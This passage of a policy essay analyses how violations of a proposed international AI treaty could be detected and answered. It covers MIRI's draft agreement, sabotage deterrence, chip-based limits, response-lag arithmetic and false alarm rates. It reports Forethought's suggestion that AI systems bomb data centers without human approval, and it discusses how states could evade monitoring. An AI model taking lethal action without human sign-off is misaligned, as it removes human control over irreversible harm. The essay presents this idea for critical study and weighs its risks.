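Someone who prioritizes detection can also argue that heavy penalties discourage states from signing, while better detection doesn't. The illustrative calculation below, which does not come from any of the proposals, shows when this would be true.

Let *W* be what membership is worth to a state that intends to comply, *e* the chance that other members wrongly find it in violation, and *L* what it loses if they do. Joining is worthwhile if

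*W* > *e·L*.

Suppose that joining is worth 4 to the state (*W*) and the chance of a wrongful finding (*e*) is 10 percent. With a penalty of 20, the state expects to gain 2 by joining. With a penalty of 50, it expects to lose 1, so it stays out. Catching more real violations would not change this, because the state doesn't plan to commit any. If the chance of a wrongful finding fell to 2 percent, the state would expect to gain 3 even with a penalty of 50, and it would join.

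The result assumes that staying out of the treaty costs nothing, and that *W* and the chance of a wrongful finding stay the same when the penalty rises. But a harsher penalty may deter other members from cheating, which would make membership more valuable, and governments may demand better evidence before they impose a severe penalty.

The state also has to be sure that it will comply. Many governments would like to keep the option of cheating in case circumstances change, and better detection makes that option less valuable. In the earlier example, a state gains 10 if its cheating goes unanswered and loses 20 if it draws a response, and a detected violation has a 20 percent chance of drawing one. The option is then worth 7 when monitors catch half of all violations and 4.3 when they catch 95 percent. Both penalties and detection would put off a government that thinks this way.

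Detection can also directly discourage states from joining. In the test ban talks, Moscow objected mostly to inspectors, whom it suspected of spying, and penalties hardly came up. AI companies and governments have at least as much to hide. So the participation objection is a fair warning about combining severe penalties with unreliable evidence, but it doesn't show that states will accept detection more readily than enforcement.

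### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI has also produced the most detailed text on what should follow a violation, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think building it with current methods would probably cause human extinction.

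Their draft prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to be kept in a monitored facility. Having fewer facilities makes the chips easier to monitor and to disable, and the authors expect the prospect of having chips disabled to deter violations.

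The draft makes a violation easier to prove. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is aiming at superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to show intent. This avoids the kind of argument Moscow and Washington had about the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The presumption also covers developers who were merely careless, but a state that finds an illegal run in its own territory has to stop it and report it, which gives an honest government a way to correct a mistake.

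A suspicion can then lead to increasingly serious steps.

| Step | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any party | The accused acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | The Executive Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours, and at most 20 inspections a year in one party's territory |
| Extra monitoring or restrictions, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions | The Executive Council, by consensus | The council must first find a violation |
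| "Protective Actions," such as sabotage, seizing chips or attacking a facility | Any party | Credible evidence, and a last resort except in emergencies |

Before taking a Protective Action, a party is normally supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or force regime change. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

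### When the accused has a veto

The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It acts only by consensus, so if the United States accuses China of an illegal training run, China can block both the inspection and the finding of a violation. The council can discipline smaller states when its two members agree, much as the UN Security Council can when no permanent member objects, but it can't discipline either of the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

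The injured party could still use its own intelligence and impose its own sanctions. If those failed, it could only take Protective Actions, which it could do without anyone's consent. The council is supposed to review such actions afterward, but either member could presumably block criticism of its own conduct. The steps between a national embargo and an attack on a data center are therefore weakest in a dispute between the two main parties, where the risk of war is greatest.

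The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for such a treaty, has a version with different voting rules. Its Article III creates a conference of all the parties, which elects the Executive Council. Under Article X, a majority of the council can order a challenge inspection. An accused country could not block an inspection alone and would have to win over other members, as Iraq did in the Security Council. But the United States and China are less likely to accept rules that let them be outvoted. In defense of the smaller council, Scher and colleagues argue partly that it can act faster and reflects who has power over AI.

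The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe. A government that had just lost a major data center to a foreign missile would have to accept that the attack was necessary, proportionate and not an act of aggression. But either it had been building the system in secret, and so presumably didn't share the attacker's view of the danger, or it had been falsely accused.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such actions, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They acknowledge that these precedents show only that states can take such actions, not that the actions work. The record is discouraging, since the bombing of Iraq ended inspections for almost four years and Iran has not returned to compliance. Unlike the United States and China, neither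 country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

They expect governments to act anyway because superintelligence would threaten everyone, including the responding state. If leaders believed this, it would answer the worry that enforcers usually care less than violators. A British government in 1936 could see the Rhineland as somebody else's problem, but no government could see human extinction that way. The argument depends, however, on leaders still believing in the danger when evidence of a violation arrives. The authors say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and a government persuaded to sign could later have doubts, especially after years without a disaster.

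### States that stay out or leave

Most arms control treaties bind only their members, but the MIRI draft allows Protective Actions against any state or group, whether or not it has signed. It also denies non-members access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. A state that fears wrongful punishment therefore can't escape that risk by staying out, and it would lose access to these chips if it did. The objection that this fear would keep states from joining then has little force for most countries. It still applies to the United States and China, because the agreement needs both from the start and neither could easily be coerced into joining.

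Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, a state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, it can still be attacked if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

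In the treaties Iklé wrote about, an injured party could respond to cheating by resuming the forbidden activity itself, but under these rules a state that gave notice because its partner had cheated would have to give up its own chips while the cheat might keep its hidden ones. The reason given in the proposal is that a second race to superintelligence would only add to the danger. The proposal acknowledges, though, that leaders might weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

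The paper mentions harsher ways to hold members to the agreement, though its draft uses none of them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several countries, so a departing state's chips would stop working if the others withheld approval. Another option is to put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them.

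MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accepts that states will adopt the agreement in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. The American and Chinese commitments of 2026 loosely fit the first two stages. For these early stages, the summary mentions channels, disclosures and tests of verification, but no response to a broken promise. A party could therefore learn that small breaches have no consequences before the treaty's penalties exist, unless governments choose to respond to those breaches anyway.

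### Sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, with no treaty needed. In their view, a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

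This has an advantage over the MIRI draft because it doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement or find anyone in violation. A state acts because it fears a rival's project, much as states with a direct stake were the most likely to enforce the older treaties.

But there is also no agreed limit, so each government would have to judge from outside when a rival's ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance, and a mistake in either direction could be disastrous. A nuclear attack is much easier to recognize than an advance in software. Nobody doubts that nuclear weapons would destroy a city, but sabotage might only delay a project whose owner has copies of its models elsewhere. The owner might then hide the project better, making the next warning less reliable.

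Article XII of the MIRI draft can be read as an attempt to regulate similar threats. It defines the forbidden activity, puts milder measures first and requires an attacker to explain itself. MIRI argues that frightened states may take military action whether or not a treaty mentions it, so it is safer to give them alternatives and set conditions.

### Limits built into the chip

Retaliation depends on a government's decision. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on what it calls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, suggests that AI chips could carry out part of the response. Each chip would have a secure processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, to govern how the chip can be used and to report its activity in a way others can check.

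States could use this device in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, it would report what the chips had done, and other states would retaliate against any state that broke the rules. In an agreement based on rulesets, the chips would be unable to do forbidden work. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and a government orders a run ten times as large. With verification, other countries would find out and have to decide how to respond. If the chips enforced the rules themselves, they would stop the run at the limit, so no council would need to meet.

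This would ease Iklé's problem, since leaders cannot back away from a decision they don't have to make. But a determined government would try to defeat the device, perhaps by tampering with chips, corrupting the factory that makes them or secretly stockpiling ordinary ones. Aarne and Petrie focus on detecting such attacks and assume that retaliation will deter them. Other governments would therefore still have to decide how to respond, though the decision might be easier. Breaking open a sealed processor is harder to explain away as a misunderstanding than exceeding a training limit, so the evidence of bad faith should be clearer.

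Detecting tampering would not be simple. Among other precautions, one proposal calls for taking apart about one in a thousand finished devices for detailed testing. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent. A state would need many compromised devices to train a large model in secret, but according to the proposal, stealing a powerful model might take only one.

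The countries would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which two rival blocs each make a security processor, and the chip locks itself if the two processors disagree. They warn that if one bloc designed the whole processor for the other's chips, that bloc might be able to restrict the chips in unexpected ways. Baker and colleagues have a similar concern about any verification tool that can also shut things down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use.

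The safeguard of requiring several governments to approve a shutdown of a violator's chips can also protect the violator, because one friendly government could block the shutdown. If the chips instead need a license that expires unless all of the governments renew it, any one of them can stop the chips by not renewing, as with snapback. That would be a formidable penalty, so a government might also use it to win an unrelated trade dispute.

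Researchers have also suggested building limits into the AI systems themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their owners' instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. A government that depended on such agents for much of its research might have trouble using them to cheat. Scher and Thiergart, who discuss a similar idea, think it is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. This approach would also require verifying that a government had not replaced its agents with more obedient ones.

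### Where these authors disagree

The proposals disagree most about where the political will to respond would come from. Scher and Thiergart assume political commitment so that they can study detection. The later MIRI draft relies on an understanding of the danger to create that will, while Hendrycks and his coauthors expect it to come from rivalry. Building rules into chips is meant to reduce the need for it. If fear of superintelligence proves strong and lasting, the MIRI draft has a better chance of working than any of the older treaties, but hardware limits would matter more if leaders are likely to waver.

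The proposals also differ on which mistake is worse. Baker and colleagues worry about verification that leaks secrets or concentrates power, so they want several parties to agree before anyone uses it to enforce the rules. MIRI considers a single undetected or unanswered project potentially fatal, and its treaty would let one state act on credible evidence. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely than MIRI does could reasonably think that the treaty creates more danger than it removes, because it gives nuclear powers a legal argument for attacking each other's data centers.

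MIRI and the verification researchers also differ on what to work on now. MIRI has written out a full response to violations of an agreement that no government has accepted. The verification researchers have left much of the response for later, when states may be able to detect a violation but have no agreed plan for dealing with it.

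## Setting AI verification requirements from the available responses

Negotiators of an AI agreement could start with the response and work backward. They would pick a response that the injured parties would really carry out, estimate how long it would take, and find out whose consent it needs. Those answers would determine what monitors have to discover, how early, and how convincing the evidence has to be.

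Technical research often starts from the sensors instead. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a hidden data center must be to escape detection. They put the limit for satellites at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw. In the one study they rely on, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They say their analysis does not cover what should follow detection. Negotiators can use a size limit to judge whether monitors can find a site, but not whether they will find it soon enough, because that depends on how long the response takes.

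### Six responses compared

The inspection deadline in this table comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other speeds, the costs, and the standards of evidence are rough judgments.

| Response | Speed | Cost to the responder | Reversible? | Evidence needed | Who decides | How a violator could discourage, circumvent or absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of approval, if the accused state cooperates | Low | Yes, except for leaked secrets | Credible suspicion | An executive council | Allege spying; move the chips; admit to a minor lapse |
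| Loss of shared benefits, such as access to joint AI infrastructure | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Yes | Violation more likely than not | The members that provide the benefits | Threaten to leave; borrow a friendly state's access; rely on its own systems |
| Stop to chip supply | Days to order, months or years to matter | Lost sales and possible trade retaliation | Mostly, unless the violator builds its own industry | Strong, and fit to share with allies | Governments of a few supplier countries | Threaten other supplies; smuggle; stockpile |
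| Sanctions | Weeks to adopt, months or years to hurt | Lost trade | Yes | Strong and public | National governments or the UN Security Council | Divide the coalition; trade through third countries; let its population bear the hardship |
| Resumed development by others | Months | Very high if the technology is as dangerous as feared | Hardly, since nobody can unlearn a discovery | Strong | Each government | Offer new talks; hide its lead; accept a race it expects to win |
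| Sabotage or force | Hours to weeks, if prepared | Possibly war | No | Very strong | Any government able to act | Threaten retaliation; disperse chips and copy the model; rebuild |

An inspection can end a hidden training run if the host government cooperates. If that government ordered the run, only sabotage or force would stop it, unless the chips need a license that other countries can let expire. Sanctions, lost benefits and a chip embargo would punish the violator but leave it with its model. These penalties can deter even if they take effect after training ends, if the violator expects them and doesn't expect the model to protect it from them. That second condition may be harder to meet with AI than with most weapons, because a government that thinks its new model will transform its economy or its armed forces may believe it can withstand any embargo.

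The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that controls on chip supply can support both verification and enforcement, because chips are physical objects that governments can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The supply chain is also narrow. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. However, a chip embargo doesn't affect the chips a violator already has, so it works best against a state that needs new chips every year to keep up and worst against one that has stockpiled enough for a single decisive run.

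The nearest equivalent to Iklé's restorative measures is for the other parties to resume development. But if the parties signed an AI agreement because they feared losing control of the technology, resuming development would bring back that danger, so a violator may doubt that the others would do it. A violator that shares their view of the danger may also fear that they would.

### When enforcement would cost the enforcer most

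A response can be fast and technically ready but still unlikely to happen. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is an example. Its main steps, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, are for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centers that both sides can audit.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organization broadly sympathetic to the plan, describes how the United States and China would enforce it. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese data centers would be in Canada, within America's reach. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. If China caught the United States cheating, it could withhold the messages and destroy the American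 data centers.

Forethought's main worry is that China would decide not to enforce the agreement by destroying American data centers. The fear of retaliation that keeps countries from launching nuclear attacks would also keep them from enforcing the agreement, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centers would lose its own in return. The American project might also have copied its model elsewhere before the attack. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, and Forethought calculates that after mutual destruction China would go from having half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

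China might enforce the agreement anyway if its leaders were convinced that the American project could end in an uncontrollable AI. But that conviction would have to survive changes of government and heavy lobbying. Designers who start from the response should notice this doubt about enforcement before they spend years perfecting detection. If nobody would carry out the response, they need a milder one, even if it does less damage.

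### A worked example of response lag

Suppose, in an invented example, that a government wants to train a model secretly with 10²⁶ operations. It has 10,000 hidden chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 289 days.

The response lag is the time from the start of a violation until a response takes effect. If monitors need 60 days to detect the run and 30 to confirm it, and governments need 60 days to decide on a response and 90 to carry it out, the lag is 240 days. A response that can stop the run would then take effect 49 days before the run was due to end.

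If engineers halve the detection time, they save 30 days. If the parties authorize the response in advance, so that a decision takes 7 days instead of 60, they save 53 days without any new equipment. Execution is the longest step, and halving it by drafting orders and preparing customs officials beforehand would save another 45 days. The two largest savings would therefore be lost if the whole research budget went to sensors.

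Confirmation could also be faster. Scher and colleagues give an accused state 5 days to explain itself, compared with 10 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They hope their deadlines are short enough that worried governments will wait for a ruling before acting alone. However, both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, which gives the accused another chance to stall. Agreeing on a list of inspectors in advance would help.

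The 49-day margin may be too small, because the run is already 83 percent complete by day 240 and developers normally save copies of a model during training. If a half-trained model is already dangerous, the response has to take effect by about day 145. Faster detection and advance authorization together reduce the lag to 157 days, which is still too long.

The margin also shrinks over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a year later the same chips could train a model as capable as the one in the example in 96 days. After about two months, a lag of 240 days would be too long, and after less than seven months, so would a lag of 157 days. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as computing power. A single discovery could shrink the margin even faster. By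 the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of progress at once.

### When the run is faster than the response

With 50,000 chips, the run takes 58 days. Even with the improved lag of 157 days, the response would come 99 days after the model is finished, so monitors would have to notice signs of the run before training begins.

To be useful, detection must come early enough to leave time for confirmation, decision and execution before the run ends. Those three steps take 180 days in the original example and 127 with advance authorization.

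| Hidden chips | Length of run | Latest detection if a decision takes 60 days | Latest detection if a decision takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | Day 109 | Day 162 |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 35 days before the run starts | Day 18 |
| 50,000 | 58 days | 122 days before the run starts | 69 days before the run starts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 151 days before the run starts | 98 days before the run starts |

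All of these clusters are large enough for satellites to see if nobody hides them. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

Smaller clusters are harder to detect but also slower. A site with 1,000 chips draws about 1 megawatt and can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, but it would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. That delay only helps if runs below 10²⁶ operations are safe. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with outright limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The 1,000-chip site would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in 29 days. The disagreement about where danger begins therefore matters at least as much for verification as sensor quality does. A violator could also shorten the run by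 linking several small sites.

### Earlier warning signs

A government has to obtain chips and build or convert a site before it can start training. Suppose diverting 50,000 chips and installing them takes 180 days, and the whole project, including the training run, takes 238. If monitors notice the missing chips 60 days after the diversion starts, a response that follows the original steps takes effect on day 240, two days after the run ends. With advance authorization, it takes effect on day 187, when the run is a week old and about 12 percent complete. Neither improvement was enough by itself when the timeline began with the training run, but advance authorization is enough here because monitors are watching for an earlier event.

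The disadvantage is that missing chips are weaker evidence than an illegal run. Somebody may have miscounted them, or a smuggler may have sold them to a company with no interest in superintelligence. An agreement can partly solve this by making the earlier step itself a violation. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities works this way, since an accuser has to prove only that the chips are there, not what they were used for.

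Some responses could also limit the damage after training ends, though they cannot undo the violation. A model needs chips to run, so the other parties could try to keep the violator from using it widely by cutting off power to its declared data centers, where inspectors are already present, and by stopping new chip supplies. The violator could still run the model on its hidden chips and copy it to other countries. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which requires more invasive measures than their draft contains.

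### What monitors would have to find, and for whom

To catch the 50,000-chip project in time, monitors would need an accurate count of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research group, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The hidden project would use 0.25 percent of the total stock and 5 percent of that million. These figures come from public sources. Governments with mandatory declarations and intelligence agencies should do better, but they would have to do much better before a gap of 50,000 chips stood out.

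This makes the initial count especially important. If the parties track every new chip from the factory, later hidden projects will have to rely mainly on chips concealed before the agreement took effect. Such a project might never trigger a missing-chip alarm, because nobody knew the chips existed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* predicts that the initial round-up will leave little opportunity for such projects. It adds that a secret network spread over tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit each one, and any technician could report it. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers, partly because many sites can work together on one training run.

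Who needs to see the evidence depends on who has to act. A government planning sabotage can rely on its own secret intelligence, since it has to convince only itself. A chip embargo needs the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips, the memory and the lithography machines. These governments would be giving up large sales and would reasonably ask to see the proof. Evidence for an embargo therefore has to be something the accuser can share, or come from inspectors who do not work for the accuser.

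The history of inspections supports using an independent body when many states must be convinced. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties. They think an independent body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But they note that arms control inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. If an inspectorate cannot hire people who understand large training runs, its findings would be easy to dispute despite its neutrality.

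In rough outline, a plan built around a chip embargo would require monitors to find a gap of tens of thousands of chips several months before anyone could use them, and to have records that the supplier governments can check for themselves. Because an embargo cannot stop a violator from using chips it already has, the plan would also have to include a measure that can, or rely on the threat of lasting isolation. A plan built around sabotage would need less public evidence, but it would need a precise location, which a chip count does not provide.

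### Automatic responses and false alarms

A system that acts on an alarm by itself cuts decision time to zero, leaving no chance for leaders to hesitate or allies to object. This would remove much of the problem Iklé described. Whether it is wise depends mostly on how often the alarm is wrong.

Suppose monitors check 1,000 declared data centers every month, and 1 percent of checks on compliant sites raise a false alarm. Those 12,000 checks a year would produce about 120 false alarms. If a real violation happens once a decade, only about one alarm in 1,200 is genuine. An automatic embargo would penalize a compliant country about ten times a month, and the parties would shut the system down long before it detected a real violation.

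Even much better monitoring leaves a serious risk if the response is drastic. With one false alarm in a million checks, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is about 11 percent. That risk may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a request for information, but not if it leads to an air strike. Designers could reach one in a million by requiring agreement between two independent systems that each have a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. But a bad software update or a hacker could affect both systems at once, and a third country might have reason to trick two rivals into destroying each other's data centers.

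Forethought nevertheless suggests, as a possible fix for Plan A, that highly reliable AI systems should bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation, because a human decision that took several days could come too late. It expects computing power under Plan A to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If cheating then set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, a process that might once have taken a year could finish in two weeks in 2033 or in a single day in 2040.

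If those estimates are right, no realistic council could meet in time, but that could just as well be a reason to avoid the situation. Forethought leans toward limiting the growth of computing power first, so that a broken agreement would start a slower race. A slower violation gives people more time to check whether the alarm is real.

### Graded responses and weaker evidence

The threshold for acting given earlier, *F* / (*A* + *F*), falls as the harm from a false accusation (*F*) falls, so milder or more reversible steps can be taken on weaker evidence. For simplicity, suppose that the value of acting against a real violator (*A*) is 100 for every step.

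| Step | Harm if the accused state is innocent (*F*) | Chance of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 1 | 1% |
| Focused investigation | 5 | 5% |
| Pause at some data centers | 25 | 20% |
| Sanctions | 150 | 60% |
| Attack on a facility | 1,900 | 95% |

The numbers in this table are invented. A mild step is usually worth less than a severe one against a real violator, so its threshold would be higher than shown. If a request for clarification is worth only 10, for example, it needs a 9 percent chance of a violation instead of 1 percent. Milder steps should still have lower thresholds in most cases. By this table, the earlier alarm that meant a 32 percent chance of a violation would justify a pause, and the one that meant 83 percent would justify sanctions but not an attack.

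Baker and colleagues describe a similar sequence for ambiguous findings. After asking for clarification, monitors could examine a suspicious site more closely, for example by checking more of its chips or interviewing more staff. If that settled nothing, they could ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, they could demand that the accused state switch off some or all of its known data centers while they investigate. A shutdown would rule out a continuing violation at those sites, but it could be very expensive and would not affect hidden data centers.

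Starting early with mild steps also shortens the response lag. In the worked example, each stage begins only after the previous one ends, but officials could draft sanctions during the 30 days of confirmation and consult allies while inspectors are still at work. If such preparation takes up half of the 90 days of execution, overlapping the stages saves 45 days. The responders will have done nothing irreversible if the suspicion turns out to be false.

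It makes sense to automate the mild responses and leave the severe ones to people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. They leave open how sensitive the trigger should be, but the number of available inspections limits it. If the 1,000 data centers in the example were all in two countries, the MIRI draft's quota of 20 challenge inspections a year for each country would let inspectors follow up only 40 alarms a year, so the false alarm rate could be at most about 0.33 percent. At 1 percent, two thirds of the alarms would go uninvestigated.

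For severe responses, a middle course would be for the parties to agree in advance that a confirmed violation leads to a chip embargo after seven days unless a set number of members vote to stop it. This is a softer version of snapback. Leaders would have time to catch a mistake, but they would have to defend a decision to stop the embargo. Requiring approval by several parties, as Baker and colleagues want, could restore the delay, so one compromise would be to require it only for steps that are hard to reverse.

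### Gaming a fixed response

A violator that knows exactly how others will respond can plan around it. If an embargo follows whenever 10,000 chips go missing, the violator can divert 9,000 at a time. If the penalty is a loss of chip supplies, it can stockpile chips first. Forethought describes how a government running a secret project might prepare for the destruction of its data centers by copying its model and methods to other places throughout the project and getting ready to defend its sites. Fixed triggers can also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so an agreement's definition of suspicious activity might miss a new way of training models.

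Keeping every response secret would avoid this but would give up deterrence. The parties could instead publish their planned responses and keep some of their detection methods secret. They could also announce a minimum response and reserve the right to go further, so that a violator cannot calculate its maximum loss.

Baker and colleagues suggest that enforcers could respond to small, repeated violations by imposing part of a penalty for each ambiguous incident, or the full penalty with some probability. If each of five incidents carried a 20 percent chance of the full penalty, a state that committed all five would face a 67 percent chance of suffering it at least once. Either approach would discourage a violator from staying just below the trigger, but it would also punish some states whose only fault was poor record-keeping. A random penalty would be hard to defend to an innocent country's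 parliament, so a partial one is probably more practical.

If the parties do not fix a response in advance, a violator can exploit the delay while governments argue over one. In the example, that delay gives the violator 53 days. The parties would need to judge whether a violator gains more from the extra time or from knowing the response beforehand. For fast violations, the extra time is likely to help the violator more.

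### Building the tools before agreeing on the response

The strongest reason not to wait is that Scher and Thiergart expect the research to take a long time. Work on some tools, such as data centers that rival governments both trust, has to start early for the tools to be ready when leaders want an agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* adds that investing in verification now can affect which agreements become politically possible later. A government may not even discuss penalties until it believes inspectors can tell a violation from a mistake.

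This is a good argument for starting research on tools that almost any response would need. Chip tracking is the clearest example because it helps with embargoes, inspections and early warning. Whistleblower programs are another example, and they need little new technology. Work on both can start before anyone agrees on sanctions.

The argument is weaker when researchers have to choose between improvements. If 10²⁶ operations is the danger level, lowering the smallest detectable cluster from 10,000 chips to 5,000 would mostly catch additional runs that take about 19 months. Finding missing chips two months earlier could decide whether a response stops a 50,000-chip project. Researchers can compare such improvements using a range of assumed response times, long before governments settle on one. They would need to report both how likely each method is to find a violation and how long it takes.
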